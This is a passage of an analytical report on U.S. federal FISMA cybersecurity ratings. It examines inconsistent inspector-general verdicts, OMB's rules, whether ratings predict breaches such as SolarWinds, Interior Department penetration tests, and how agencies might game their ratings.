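Small agencies are harder to follow because not every IG writes a report, and the reports that exist are not always public. For that reason, when CIGIE studied the ratings for 2020 to 2023, it left out the IGs' written reports for 2021 to 2023. It used the CyberScope data instead and removed the agencies' names. The number of small and independent agencies with ratings fell from 62 to 60 over the period, and CIGIE did not look into why. Its study can show whether small agencies are improving on average, but a citizen who wants to know about a particular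 agency depends on that agency's IG to publish a report.

### Does a bad grade invite attack?

When GAO asked officials at the 24 largest agencies how to improve the FISMA process, an IT official at HHS said that a "not effective" rating might itself encourage attacks, and suggested a scale with steps between effective and not effective.

The worry is reasonable, because a criminal choosing between two similar agencies might well pick the one rated not effective. But the verdicts narrow the choice very little, because most large agencies fail. GAO's percentages imply that between 16 and 18 of the 23 civilian agencies were rated not effective in each year from 2017 to 2020, with 16 in 2020.

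The official's remedy could make the problem worse. A scale with more steps would separate the weakest agencies from those that narrowly missed, which would help an attacker more than a label that most agencies share. Anyone can already get much of that information from the published function levels.

Incidents reported by civilian agencies fell 13 percent from 2017 to 2022, while most of the 23 agencies kept getting failing grades. According to GAO, there were 35,277 incidents in 2017, 28,581 in 2019, 32,543 in 2021 and 30,659 in 2022. If publishing the failing grades had attracted many attacks, the number of incidents might have risen as the grades accumulated.

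This is weak evidence against the official's claim. The totals cover the whole government, so they could hide a rise at the agencies with bad grades. They also include lost laptops and employees misusing their access, which have nothing to do with ratings. And an agency with poor detection may report few incidents because it misses attacks.

Individual attacks do not fit the claim especially well either. GAO lists three notable incidents from 2023. Attackers used ransomware against the U.S. Marshals Service, part of the Justice Department. Hackers linked to Russia exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer product, at the Energy Department. A China-based group got into State and Commerce department email through Microsoft 365.

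GAO had picked Justice and Energy as sources of good practices, partly because of their 2021 scores. Two of the three incidents also involved products that many organizations use, so the attackers may have searched for the product, or for valuable email, without considering anyone's grade. Three cases are too few to rule out that other attackers consider grades when choosing targets.

The written findings are more likely to cause harm than the verdict. FedScoop reported that the auditor CliftonLarsonAllen publicly listed the Department of Veterans Affairs' weak areas for 2025, including vulnerability management and access controls, but those categories are broad enough to describe most large organizations. HHS OIG's finding that one division did not require phishing-resistant logins is closer to something an attacker could use, because it suggests a method.

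A study could provide better evidence by comparing attempted attacks on each agency before and after its rating came out. IGs publish on different dates, so the study could also compare agencies with one another. If failing grades attract attackers, phishing emails and scans for open systems should increase more at HHS after its March 2026 report than at agencies with no new report that month. HHS had failed so often by then that another failing grade may have told attackers little, so an agency that fails after years of passing would make a better test.

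Researchers would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because success also depends on the quality of the defenses. They could also compare agencies with nearly identical averages whose IGs reached opposite verdicts, which would separate the effect of the label from the effect of weak security. Messages seized from criminal groups would be more direct evidence if they showed members sharing IG reports when choosing a target.

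## Does the same rating mean the same thing at two agencies?

For fiscal year 2020, the IGs of the Energy and Treasury departments both rated their departments at Level 4 for responding to attacks and at Level 3 in the four other functions that the metrics then covered. Energy's IG called its department's program effective, but Treasury's IG called its department's program not effective.

The two results come from a table GAO published in 2022, covering all 23 large civilian agencies. At the time, OMB strongly encouraged IGs to follow a majority rule, under which a program is effective if at least three of the five functions are at Level 4 or 5. Twelve of the agencies appear below, each with the number of functions that reached Level 4.

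| Agency | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Functions at Level 4 or 5 | IG's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Effective |
| General Services Administration | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Effective |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Effective |
| Agency for International Development | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Effective |
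| Homeland Security | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Effective |
| Energy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Effective |
| EPA | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Effective |
| Justice | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Not effective |
| Labor | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Not effective |
| Interior | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Not effective |
| Treasury | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Not effective |
| Office of Personnel Management | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Not effective |

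The other 11 agencies had at most one function at Level 4, and all of them failed. Applying OMB's majority rule strictly therefore gives four effective programs, not the seven that IGs reported. The difference is Homeland Security, Energy and the EPA. Justice, Labor and Interior came closer to passing than Energy or the EPA did, and their average level was 3.4, compared with 3.2 for Energy and 3.0 for the EPA and Homeland Security.

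### Why three IGs departed from the rule

The three IGs' offices gave GAO different reasons when it asked. An official at Energy's IG said that the office considers all of its work on the department, and that its reviews that year had found no systemic problems. OMB allows this kind of judgment. Treasury's IG may have had equally good reasons for following the majority rule, but readers still cannot use the verdicts to compare the two departments.

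The DHS case looks more like a mix-up. In OMB's annual report, the IG called the program effective because three functions had reached Level 4, but the ratings in the same report show only two. An official told GAO that the IG had based this judgment on raw metric scores rather than the final levels OMB published.

The EPA's IG had decided that Level 3 was good enough and did not test for anything higher. This partly explains the EPA's row of 3s, and the agency might have earned a 4 in some area if the IG had tested for it.

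In its comparison, GAO could check whether the verdicts followed from the levels, but not whether two IGs would have assigned the same levels to the same evidence. Auditors differ in how many systems they test, which gives some reason to doubt that they would. An IT official at the General Services Administration told GAO that uneven work by IGs could give higher scores to agencies whose real-world security is weaker. The official had an interest in how agencies are rated, but no obvious grievance, since the official's own agency was among the best rated. A direct test would be to have two audit teams grade one agency independently and compare their levels.

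Ratings can also change because the evaluation covers different parts of an agency. DHS rose from Level 1 to Level 4 in both identify and detect between 2019 and 2020, and from Level 1 to Level 3 in respond. According to GAO, the 2019 ratings were lower because the department's CIO had let the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, send its security reports to the Defense Department. (This appears to be the decision that DHS OIG blacked out of its public report.) The IG left the Coast Guard out of the 2020 evaluation. DHS's Level 1 in recover was instead due to a vacancy in the post of contingency planning manager.

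### How often verdicts break the rule

GAO published the same kind of table for 2021 and 2022 in its 2024 report, so the recalculation can cover three years.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective, as IGs reported (of 23) | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Effective under the majority rule (recalculated) | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Agencies that passed without meeting the rule | DHS, Energy, EPA | EPA | EPA |

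The verdict matched the rule in 64 of 69 cases, which is better than the Energy and Treasury example might suggest. But most of those 64 were "not effective" ratings. Five of the 20 "effective" ratings went to agencies that did not meet the rule, so an "effective" rating was a much less reliable guide to the underlying levels than a "not effective" one.

All five departures from the rule favored the agency. No IG in those years failed a large civilian agency that met the rule, although OMB's guidance allows IGs to do so. In 2021 the EPA and the Department of Education were both rated Level 3 in every function, but only the EPA passed.

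### GAO's two recommendations

In 2022 GAO recommended that OMB specify when IGs should use OMB's method and when they should use another, and that the overall rating have a more precise scale. The Office of Personnel Management received the same "not effective" rating as Justice, Labor and Interior, though each of those three needed only one more function at Level 4 to be rated effective.

OMB rejected both recommendations. On the guidance, it argued that IGs need freedom to adapt their reviews to an agency's mission, resources and challenges, and that prescribing when they may do so would add complexity and could limit their independence. GAO replied that it wanted clearer instructions about the freedom IGs already have and had not proposed reducing it. Officials on CIGIE's technology committee partly shared OMB's concern, saying that a list of permitted exceptions would push evaluations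 back toward compliance.

OMB argued that adding more layers to the rating scale would not give a clearer picture and that the existing criteria were sufficient. GAO said it accepted the five maturity levels and wanted to change only the overall rating of "effective" or "not effective". OMB's director refused again in a December 2023 letter, saying the existing scale already allows for plenty of context. Readers who look at the function levels do get that context, but those who see only the number of agencies rated effective, which is how GAO presents its headline result, get less of it.

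GAO has since closed the recommendation on guidance as implemented. OMB came to agree with it in December 2023, and its 2025 guidance encouraged IGs to use a single method, based on each agency's risk tolerance and the threats it faces. The recommendation for a more finely graded verdict was still open in August 2026, and OMB has told GAO that it plans no action.

GAO was probably too generous in closing the first one. It expects the new guidance to make ratings more consistent, but it cites no comparison of ratings before and after. OMB had also told IGs in December 2021 to look at the practical effect of weak controls instead of strictly checking compliance, so the 2025 advice was not entirely new. And a method based on each agency's own tolerance for risk can be consistent and still make the results harder to compare, because two agencies at the same levels ought to get different verdicts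 if one has much more to lose.

### Should Level 3 count as effective?

Some agency officials wanted OMB to lower the threshold. An IT official at the Labor Department told GAO that Level 3 should be enough to pass, and one at the National Science Foundation said that the level's name, "consistently implemented," sounds like praise, not a failing grade. Labor would have benefited from the change, while the foundation already passed comfortably.

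Sixteen IGs answered a survey on such proposals through CIGIE's technology committee. Most opposed lowering the threshold. Those who preferred the current threshold worried that agencies would lose their incentive to build the automation, monitoring and feedback that the higher levels require. Most supported a graduated verdict, and some suggested calling Level 3 "minimally effective". CISA officials also favored a graduated scale.

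The IGs' worry about incentives is plausible, but the threshold is not agencies' only motivation. Officials at the General Services Administration told GAO that their leaders care about reaching Level 5, even though an agency can be rated effective without it.

GAO's 2020 table shows what each proposal would have done. If the majority rule had required Level 3 instead of Level 4, 15 of the 23 agencies would have passed, including HHS. The passing label would then have been the imprecise one, instead of the failing label, because HHS and the National Science Foundation would have shared it. A three-step verdict would have split the agencies as follows.

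| Verdict | Condition | Agencies, 2020 (recalculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | At least three functions at Level 4 or above | Agency for International Development, General Services Administration, National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Minimally effective | At least three functions at Level 3 or above | Agriculture, Energy, EPA, HHS, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Interior, Justice, Labor, Small Business Administration, Treasury |
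| Not effective | Neither | Commerce, Education, NASA, Office of Personnel Management, Social Security Administration, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs |

Energy and Treasury end up in the same group, as do the EPA and Justice. A finer scale would therefore have removed the most embarrassing contradictions in 2020, if IGs had followed the rule. It would still have hidden some weaknesses, such as Homeland Security's Level 1 in the recover function, since the department lands in the middle group.

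Another proposal was to vary the standard by agency size. In GAO's 2024 report, 11 of 24 CIO offices and 10 of 24 IGs said the metrics should account for size. One IG's office suggested three tiers, for large, mid-size and small agencies. Tiers would make comparisons within a group fairer, but "effective" would officially mean something different in each tier.

### Most small agencies pass, and most large ones fail

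CIGIE's study of the 2020 to 2023 ratings covered 84 to 86 agencies a year and found that about 60 percent had effective programs. GAO's tables show a much lower share, with eight of 23 agencies, or 35 percent, having effective programs in 2022.

Both figures can be right because CIGIE included 60 small and independent agencies that year. Sixty percent of 84 agencies is about 50. Subtracting the eight that GAO counted as effective leaves 42, or 41 if the Defense Department, whose rating is not public, was also rated effective. So roughly 70 percent of the small agencies must have been rated effective. CIGIE's percentage gives a body the size of the Gulf Coast council the same weight as HHS, so it is a poor measure of how much federal data is in well-rated programs.

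CIGIE wrote that effectiveness was "approximately 45 percent higher" at small agencies than at large ones. It must mean 45 percentage points. If small agencies were 1.45 times as likely to pass, an overall rate of 60 percent would require about 11 of the 24 large agencies to pass each year, but GAO never counted more than eight. A gap of 45 percentage points would mean that about 28 percent of large agencies and 73 percent of small ones passed, which fits GAO's counts.

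The scores themselves are much closer together. The table shows CIGIE's averages over the four years.

| Function | Large agencies | Small and independent agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| Protect | 3.07 | 3.34 |
| Detect | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Respond | 3.58 | 3.45 |
| Recover | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Average of the five | 3.06 | 3.22 |

Small and large agencies' scores differ by 0.16 on a five-level scale, but their pass rates differ by 45 percentage points. This may be because many small agencies score just above the passing line and many large ones just below it. IGs may also use their discretion more often for small agencies, since CIGIE's own example of when to use it is a small agency with a narrow mission.

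CIGIE did not determine the cause. It suggested that large agencies find it harder to carry out a program across many divisions, which would explain lower scores but not such a large difference in verdicts. Another possible explanation is that auditors examine small agencies less thoroughly, but officials told GAO that small agencies tend to get more robust audits, while auditors at large ones concentrate on policies and do limited testing in each division. CIGIE could settle much of this with its existing data by applying the majority rule to both groups and counting how many agencies in each passed without meeting it.

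### Which functions decide the verdict

CIGIE also used logistic regression, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether an agency's level in each function predicted the IG's verdict from 2020 to 2022. One extra level in the protect function made an effective rating 3.32 times more likely, in CIGIE's words. For 2021 and 2022, one extra level in the detect function made it 3.49 times more likely.

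These multipliers presumably apply to the odds of passing, as they normally do in a logistic regression. If so, one more level in protect would raise an agency's chance of passing from 30 percent to about 59 percent, not to near certainty.

CIGIE reported no significant effect for the other three functions, even though OMB's majority rule counted all five equally. The 2020 table suggests why for two of them. Of the 23 large agencies, 15 had reached Level 4 in respond, and only one had in recover. A function in which most agencies get the same result does little to separate those that pass overall from those that fail. The regression therefore helps explain how IGs grade, but it is not evidence that protect and detect matter more for security.

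### Breaks in the series

IGs rated six of the 23 large civilian agencies effective in both 2017 and 2018, five in 2019, seven in 2020, five in 2021 and eight in 2022. For 2023, CIGIE put the large agencies' pass rate about 4 percentage points above the 2020 level, which is equivalent to one more agency. The best years came after OMB changed what it was measuring, so the increase may not reflect progress.

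The clearest break in the ratings came in 2022, when IGs went from assessing 57 metrics to assessing only the 20 core ones. The share of large agencies rated effective rose by 12 percentage points from the year before, while the share of small agencies rated effective fell by 9. CIGIE noted that the switch to core metrics had changed the ratings of both groups. That switch is a simpler explanation than security improving at large agencies and worsening at small ones in the same year.

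OMB also began counting supply chain metrics toward the ratings in 2022, after a one-year grace period. The new metrics may well be why the Agency for International Development fell from Level 4 to Level 2 in identify, the function that then included suppliers, and did not fall in any other function.

In 2023 IGs switched from modes to averages. The 2020 table shows how much this can matter. Averaging the published function levels gives the National Science Foundation 4.4, the General Services Administration 4.0, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Agency for International Development 3.8 each. With a cut-off at 4, only two agencies would have passed in 2020. With a cut-off at 3.5, the same four would have passed as under the majority rule. (IGs now average the metrics themselves, so their figures would differ a little from these.)

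In 2025, supplier risk moved from the identify function to the new govern function, so an agency's level in identify could rise without any change in its security. CISA still describes the 2025 metrics as a continuation of the cycle that began in 2022. Ratings from 2025 and 2026 should be easier to compare, since OMB kept the questions the same.

### Recent ratings

The contradictions GAO found in 2020 persisted in 2025. The AbilityOne Commission is a small federal body that oversees a jobs program for people who are blind or have significant disabilities. For 2025, the accounting firm Harper, Rains, Knight & Company found the commission's maturity levels "consistently implemented" (Level 3) and rated its information security program effective, according to AbilityOne Commission OIG's *Evaluation of the Commission's FY 2025 FISMA*. NASA was also at Level 3 that year, but its IG concluded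 that this fell short of effective, according to NASA OIG's *Evaluation of NASA's Information Security Program* (2025).

Both verdicts may be right. NASA runs spacecraft and holds technology that foreign governments want, so OMB's guidance gives NASA's IG good reason to expect more. The firm did find a weakness at the commission and recommended, among other things, checking every computer for unauthorized software and changing settings so that nobody can install it. A reader who saw only the verdicts would conclude that the commission has the more mature program, but the maturity levels do not support that conclusion.

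"Not effective" also covers a wide range. According to SBA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*, the Small Business Administration had defined its policies for 2025 but not carried them out consistently, which is the description of Level 2. NASA was one level higher and received the same verdict. FedScoop reported that the SBA missed OMB's baseline in nine of ten domains but earned Level 5 in the tenth, incident response. A company deciding whether to trust the agency with its loan application could not learn either fact from the verdict.

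The EPA has kept its "effective" rating, at Level 3 in 2020, 2021 and 2022 and at Level 4 for 2025. It may have improved a lot in between, but some of the rise could come from its IG testing for higher levels, since the IG did not test above Level 3 in 2020 or above Level 4 in 2025.

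## Do better-rated agencies withstand attacks better?

Even with every IG grading by the same standard, the ratings would be a poor guide to security if what IGs grade has little to do with whether attacks succeed. If the ratings are valid, agencies at higher levels should suffer fewer successful intrusions, notice them sooner, and do better in simulated attacks.

There is little public evidence. Real intrusions have hit well-rated and badly rated agencies at similar rates, but there are too few cases to conclude that the ratings are useless. Simulated attacks are more informative, and those at the Interior Department suggest that an agency can earn Level 4 in a function and still fail badly at part of it.

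### Why incident counts are a poor test

Comparing the number of incidents each agency reports is an imperfect test, because the number depends partly on how well the agency detects them. For example, "improper usage", in which authorized users break the rules, was the second most common type of incident in fiscal year 2022. According to GAO, OMB took this as a sign that agencies can detect violations but often lack automated ways to prevent them. A high count may therefore mean that an agency monitors its staff closely.

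Researchers cannot easily remove such cases, because the largest category that year was "other/unknown". The Defense Department has left out how the attack began in 68 percent of its incident reports.

Attackers also choose their targets. A foreign intelligence service probably wants the State Department's email more than the National Science Foundation's, whatever their ratings. Large departments tend to get worse ratings than small agencies, so badly rated agencies could suffer more intrusions just because they are bigger and more interesting to attackers.

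Response times allow a rough check on the ratings. In 2022 the large civilian agencies took an average of 20 days to resolve an incident, but two of them took 131 and 168 days. GAO did not name the two, but both were rated Level 3 or above for responding to attacks that year, as were all 23 agencies in its ratings table. The ratings may still have been fair, because agencies reported the times themselves and may contain an attack long before they close the case.

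### The SolarWinds intrusion

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hacked SolarWinds, whose Orion software many federal agencies used to manage their networks, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). Customers then received software updates containing malicious code. The hack became public on 13 December 2020, about ten weeks after fiscal year 2020 ended, so that year's ratings are the natural ones to compare.

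GAO, citing a National Security Council official, put the number of compromised federal agencies at nine, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. News outlets compiled the names from agencies' disclosures. A list from the publisher PubKGroup includes seven of the 23 large civilian agencies, if components such as the National Institutes of Health count as part of their parent departments.

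The damage varied by agency. The Justice Department said the hackers had accessed the email accounts of around 3 percent of its employees. FedScoop reported that they got into the accounts of high-ranking officials at Commerce and reached networks of the National Nuclear Security Administration at Energy.

| IG's verdict for 2020 | Agencies on the list | Share of agencies with that verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
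| Effective | Energy, Homeland Security | 2 of 7 (29 percent) |
| Not effective | Commerce, HHS, Justice, State, Treasury | 5 of 16 (31 percent) |

The two shares are almost the same, but GAO's count of nine suggests that the list is missing two agencies. If both had effective ratings, the shares would be 57 and 31 percent, and the better-rated agencies would look worse. If both were rated not effective, the shares would be 29 and 44 percent, and the ratings would look useful. (The missing two may also be outside the group of 23.)

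The result also depends on how strictly one applies OMB's majority rule, which Energy and Homeland Security did not meet in 2020 even though both were rated effective. Under a strict reading, none of the four effective agencies is on the list, compared with seven of the other 19. This is weak evidence for the ratings, because hackers picking seven of the 23 agencies at random would miss all four about one time in five. The four are also less obvious targets for spies than State or Treasury.

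A bigger problem is that exposure depended on whether an agency used Orion and had installed the compromised update. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received that update, but that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. An agency that did not use Orion could not be hacked this way, however poor its security program. An agency that installed updates promptly, as good patching requires, may have been more exposed than one that was slow.

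The 2020 ratings also did not cover the most relevant defense, supplier risk management. OMB added questions about it to the IG metrics only in 2021. GAO reported in December 2020 that 14 of the 23 agencies had adopted none of the basic practices for securing their technology supply chains, and that no agency had adopted all of them, according to Claims Journal (2020). NIST had recommended these practices in 2015, and OMB had required them since 2016. Since almost every agency was weak in this area, ratings of their other defenses were unlikely to predict which agencies would be breached.

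### Incidents in 2022 and 2023

Civilian agencies reported three major incidents in fiscal year 2022, according to GAO. A process failure at the Department of Agriculture exposed the names, social security numbers and other details of 69,708 people. A flaw in a vendor's loan registration website exposed personal data held for the Department of Education. A breach at the Treasury's Internal Revenue Service exposed data from forms filed by tax-exempt organizations. Of the three departments, only Education had an effective rating that year.

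The three notable attacks of 2023 affected four departments. Justice, whose Marshals Service suffered the ransomware attack, had been rated effective for 2022, while Energy, State and Commerce had not.

| Incidents | Agencies rated effective | Agencies rated not effective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds (2020 ratings) | 2 of 7 | 5 of 16 |
| Major incidents of 2022 (2022 ratings) | 1 of 8 | 2 of 15 |
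| Notable attacks of 2023 (2022 ratings) | 1 of 8 | 3 of 15 |
| Total | 4 of 23 | 10 of 46 |

Overall, incidents affected 17 percent of the effective group and 22 percent of the other group. The effective group should have the lower share if the ratings are valid, but one more incident in that group would have made the shares equal. The total also combines Russian espionage with an administrative error, and it counts several departments more than once.

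### Simulated attacks on the Interior Department

Simulated attacks avoid some of these problems because the testers pick the target and know about every attempt, including those that staff miss. Interior's OIG has reported on at least four such exercises. The department's overall rating was "not effective" in 2020, 2021 and 2022, so some poor results were to be expected. But it reached Level 4 in protect or detect in each of those years, so the test results can be compared with the ratings for those functions.

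| Exercise | Date | Result | IG's level for the closest year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break into wireless networks | Reported September 2020 | Testers got in, and staff did not notice | Protect 4, detect 3 (2020) |
| Crack employees' passwords | Finished by mid-2021 | Testers cracked 21 percent | Protect 3 (2021) |
| Attack public-facing systems | May to November 2021 | Staff detected the attacks | Detect 4 (2021) |
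| Steal data from a cloud system | Between March 2022 and June 2023 | Staff and software missed every attempt | Protect 4, detect 4 (2022) |

For the wireless tests, the OIG's staff built portable units for less than $200 each, hid them in backpacks and purses, and controlled them by smartphone from places open to visitors. The Hill's *Interior Department watchdog ‘highly successful’ at hacking agency’s networks* reported that neither IT staff nor security guards noticed the tests. Greenblatt (2023), then Interior's IG, concluded in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Examining Ongoing Cybersecurity Threats Within the Department of the Interior*, that the department had not operated a secure wireless network. The department later carried out all 14 of the OIG's recommendations.

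The testers had cracked so many passwords during the wireless tests that the OIG decided to test passwords across the whole department. Computers store passwords as "hashes", scrambled versions that nobody can directly unscramble. An attacker who steals the hashes can still guess a password, scramble the guess in the same way, and see whether the result matches. The OIG spent less than $15,000 on a machine to do this and loaded it with words from past data breaches, dictionaries, government jargon and pop culture.

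The machine cracked 13,924 passwords in the first 90 minutes and another 4,250 over the next eight weeks. In total, it cracked the passwords for 18,174 of the department's 85,944 active accounts, including 288 accounts with elevated privileges and 362 belonging to senior government employees.

The OIG published the study in January 2023, but it had given the department a list of the cracked accounts as of 8 June 2021. The study should therefore be compared with the 2021 rating, when the protect function was at Level 3, rather than the 2020 or 2022 rating, when it was at Level 4. But the department's password rules may well have been just as weak in 2020, because testers were already cracking passwords easily in the wireless evaluation.

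Staff did follow the department's password complexity policy consistently, as Level 3 requires. According to Greenblatt, 99.99 percent of the cracked accounts met the department's rules, which required 12 characters and at least three of four character types. "Password-1234" met those rules, and 478 active accounts used it. The policy was bad, so following it consistently did little to keep attackers out.

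On other points, Level 3 looks generous. The department had not consistently required a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, for 89 percent of its most important systems. It had also left 6,243 accounts open after more than 45 days without use, against its own policy. But the protect function covers many other controls, and the OIG started its test with the hashes, which a real attacker would first have to steal.

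The tests of public-facing systems are the best evidence in favor of the ratings. The OIG found serious problems in similar tests in 2015 and 2018, but in 2021 the department detected the simulated attacks and fixed the confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Interior’s Cyber Threat Detection and Defenses are Sufficient, OIG Finds* (2022). Interior's maturity level for the detect function rose from 3 to 4 that year. However, the OIG warned that its tests were broad and did not imitate attackers with the time and resources to focus on particular systems.

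The OIG then imitated a more capable attacker. According to DOI OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024), its testers spent a week trying to steal fake personal data from a cloud system that held real data on tens of thousands of federal employees. They ran more than 100 tests and extracted over a gigabyte of data. The department's data loss prevention software blocked none of the tests, and its security analysts recognized none of them as malicious, although the techniques were well known.

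This exercise is harder to match to a rating. The tests took place between March 2022 and June 2023, according to SC Magazine's *Department of Interior OIG successfully hacks agency cloud in test*, so the week in question may have come after fiscal year 2022 ended. The testers also attacked only one of the department's more than 100 cloud systems. Still, the department considered that system a high-value asset and had never run the required regular tests of its data protections, which is hard to reconcile with a Level 4 rating.

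Interior's good result in 2021 and its bad result in the cloud exercise can both be accurate. In 2021 the testers attacked from outside, while in the cloud exercise they acted as intruders taking data out. Interior may have been good at noticing attempts to break in and bad at noticing stolen data leaving, a difference that a single level for "detect" does not show.

Interior also ranked differently on two official scores. Greenblatt told Congress that OMB had used FISMA metrics to score 23 agencies and that Interior came last, with 68 percent. But Interior's function levels for 2022 average 3.4, which puts it joint eighth of the 23. Greenblatt did not say which metrics or year OMB had used, and OMB may have relied on figures from CIOs.

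### Red-team results are hard to find

In fiscal year 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received an effective rating at Level 4, and a CISA red team tested its defenses, according to the commission's letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security (NRC, 2026). Comparing the rating with the test results could have been useful, but the letter does not include those results. The commission cited its rating as the evidence of its maturity and reported six security incidents for the year, none of them major.

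The team may have found strong defenses or got in on the first day. The commission has good reason to keep specific flaws private, but disclosing whether the team got in and how long staff took to notice probably wouldn't help an attacker much.

According to GAO, 13 of the 23 large civilian agencies had a red team in 2022, and only 318 of 6,218 systems (5 percent) went through a red-team exercise. Agencies used automated tools to test the security of 20 percent of systems.

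Even so, a few hundred exercises a year would be enough to start checking the ratings. Ideally, one team would use the same methods to attack agencies with different ratings, without knowing which agency had which rating. It would record whether it got in, how long staff took to notice, and whether it could take data out. Researchers could then compare the results with each agency's function levels for the same year, adjusting for the agency's size and systems.

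With only 23 agencies, a single year's tests would show a relationship between ratings and results only if it were strong. Adding small agencies or repeating the tests over several years would help detect a weaker one. The researchers could publish the overall relationship without naming any agency or flaw.

### What agencies and IGs think of the metrics

For its 2024 report, GAO surveyed the CIO offices and IGs of the 24 largest agencies, including the Defense Department, about the metrics they use. CIO offices graded each CIO metric as "useful", "somewhat useful" or "not useful" and explained why, and IGs did the same for the IG metrics.

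Twelve of the 24 CIO offices and 10 of 23 IGs said that the metrics do not always accurately evaluate whether a security program is effective. (The General Services Administration's IG did not answer because a contractor does its evaluation.) CIO offices have an interest in blaming the metrics for poor ratings. The IGs' answers are stronger evidence because their own council helps write the metrics.

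The most common complaint from CIO offices, which 21 of the 24 made to GAO, was that the CIO metrics were not clearly tied to performance goals. Fifteen singled out the metrics on penetration tests and similar checks. An agency has to report how many systems it tested but has no target for how many to test. One office said agencies often have to guess what a metric is for, which can lead to inaccurate reporting.

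Fifteen CIO offices and nine IGs wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance. Several IG officials said evaluations should reflect how well an agency handles real security problems, rather than how well it writes policies. Ten CIO offices and 12 IGs also wanted better metrics on staffing, such as how many of its necessary security jobs an agency has filled.

One CIO office gave an example of how an encryption metric can mislead. Suppose an agency has ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data. The tenth is made up of 100,000 devices that store sensitive data unencrypted. The agency can accurately report that 90 percent of its systems encrypt stored data, although only 9 of its 100,009 machines (about 0.01 percent) do.

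This is a CIO metric, so an IG would not necessarily give the agency a high maturity level. But the same problem affects government-wide figures. For 2022, the large civilian agencies reported encrypting stored data on 79 percent of their systems, and those systems could have held most of the agencies' data or very little of it.

OMB told GAO that the metrics are meant to track agencies' progress on the administration's priorities. A metric can do that well without predicting which agencies will be breached. OMB also objected that adjusting metrics for an agency's size or budget would make agencies harder to compare, and that changing too many metrics at once would make progress harder to measure.

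Agencies have nonetheless found the process useful. In GAO's earlier survey, officials at all 24 agencies said that FISMA and its reporting had made their security programs more effective, and those at 14 agencies said "to a great extent". An annual evaluation can push an agency to fix problems even if the final rating is a poor guide to its security.

### Why programs fall short

GAO also asked the 24 IGs how far five common problems had contributed to ineffective programs at their agencies.

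| Problem | IGs who called it a factor | IGs who called it a significant factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers not held accountable | 21 | 7 |
| Too few resources | 19 | 4 |
| Trouble finding and keeping staff | 14 | 4 |
| Unclear management roles | 12 | 3 |
| Divisions that govern themselves | 9 | 4 |

In the IGs' published reports for 2022, GAO found that the most common causes were instead gaps in standards, such as outdated or missing policies, and gaps in quality control, meaning that nobody had made sure staff met the requirements. This may be because auditors can document a missing policy more easily than a manager's lack of interest. The two sets of findings may also describe the same failure, since policies tend to go out of date when no manager is accountable for them.

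To learn what works, GAO interviewed officials at five agencies whose function levels for 2021 added up to at least 15 out of 25. Officials at all five credited good internal communication, and most credited centralized policies. GAO dropped a sixth agency after the agency's IG pointed out inconsistencies in what officials had said. Since GAO did not interview low-scoring agencies, it could not tell whether they lacked these practices. It also selected agencies by their ratings, so the interviews are better evidence about how to earn a high rating than about how to stop an attack.

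GAO recommended that OMB develop metrics on the causes IGs had identified, such as weak accountability. It also recommended linking the CIO and IG metrics to performance goals and changing them to better reflect staffing, agency size and risk. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. In January 2025 it told GAO it was taking action but gave no details, and GAO still listed both recommendations as open in July 2026.

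That status may be out of date, because GAO last updated it in February 2025, two months before OMB finalized that year's metrics. The new metrics added the govern function, which partly addresses the first recommendation.

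## How can the ratings be gamed, and are they?

An agency games its rating if it raises the rating without improving its security to match. Some agencies have earned good ratings while lacking a reliable list of their own systems. But there is little evidence that anyone did this deliberately, and most of the argument that agencies game their ratings is based on their incentives.

Gaming a rating means keeping a weakness out of the auditor's view or making it count for less. Honest disagreement about risk is not gaming. For fiscal year 2025, the IG at the Department of Veterans Affairs reported long-standing weaknesses, and the department replied that the findings did "not fully reflect the current state" of its program, according to MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees*. The department may be wrong, but it argued in public and the weaknesses stayed in the audit.

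| Route | How it could raise the rating | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shifting work to what IGs score | Staff improve graded areas and neglect larger risks | Accounts from a few officials |
| Writing policies for the auditor | Documents stand in for practice | Real cases, but the scale limits the gain |
| Leaving systems out | IGs cannot grade systems they do not know about | Strong on the omissions, weak on the motive |
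| Closing recommendations on paper | Old problems appear solved | Weak checks on closure, no clear false closure |
| Raising easy metrics | High levels offset low ones in an average | The arithmetic works, but the motive is unproven |
| Lobbying | OMB lowers the threshold, or an IG uses discretion generously | Open lobbying, mostly unsuccessful |

### Shifting work to what IGs score

GAO's *Concerted Effort Needed to Improve Federal Performance Measures* (2009) warned that performance measures can strongly influence how organizations and people behave. It also found that OMB was collecting measures that did not show whether security controls worked.

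An IT official at the Social Security Administration later gave GAO an example. The official said that if one employee has not completed security training, the agency does not count as compliant with that requirement and must then spend resources on improving its rating instead of on other risks that may be larger.

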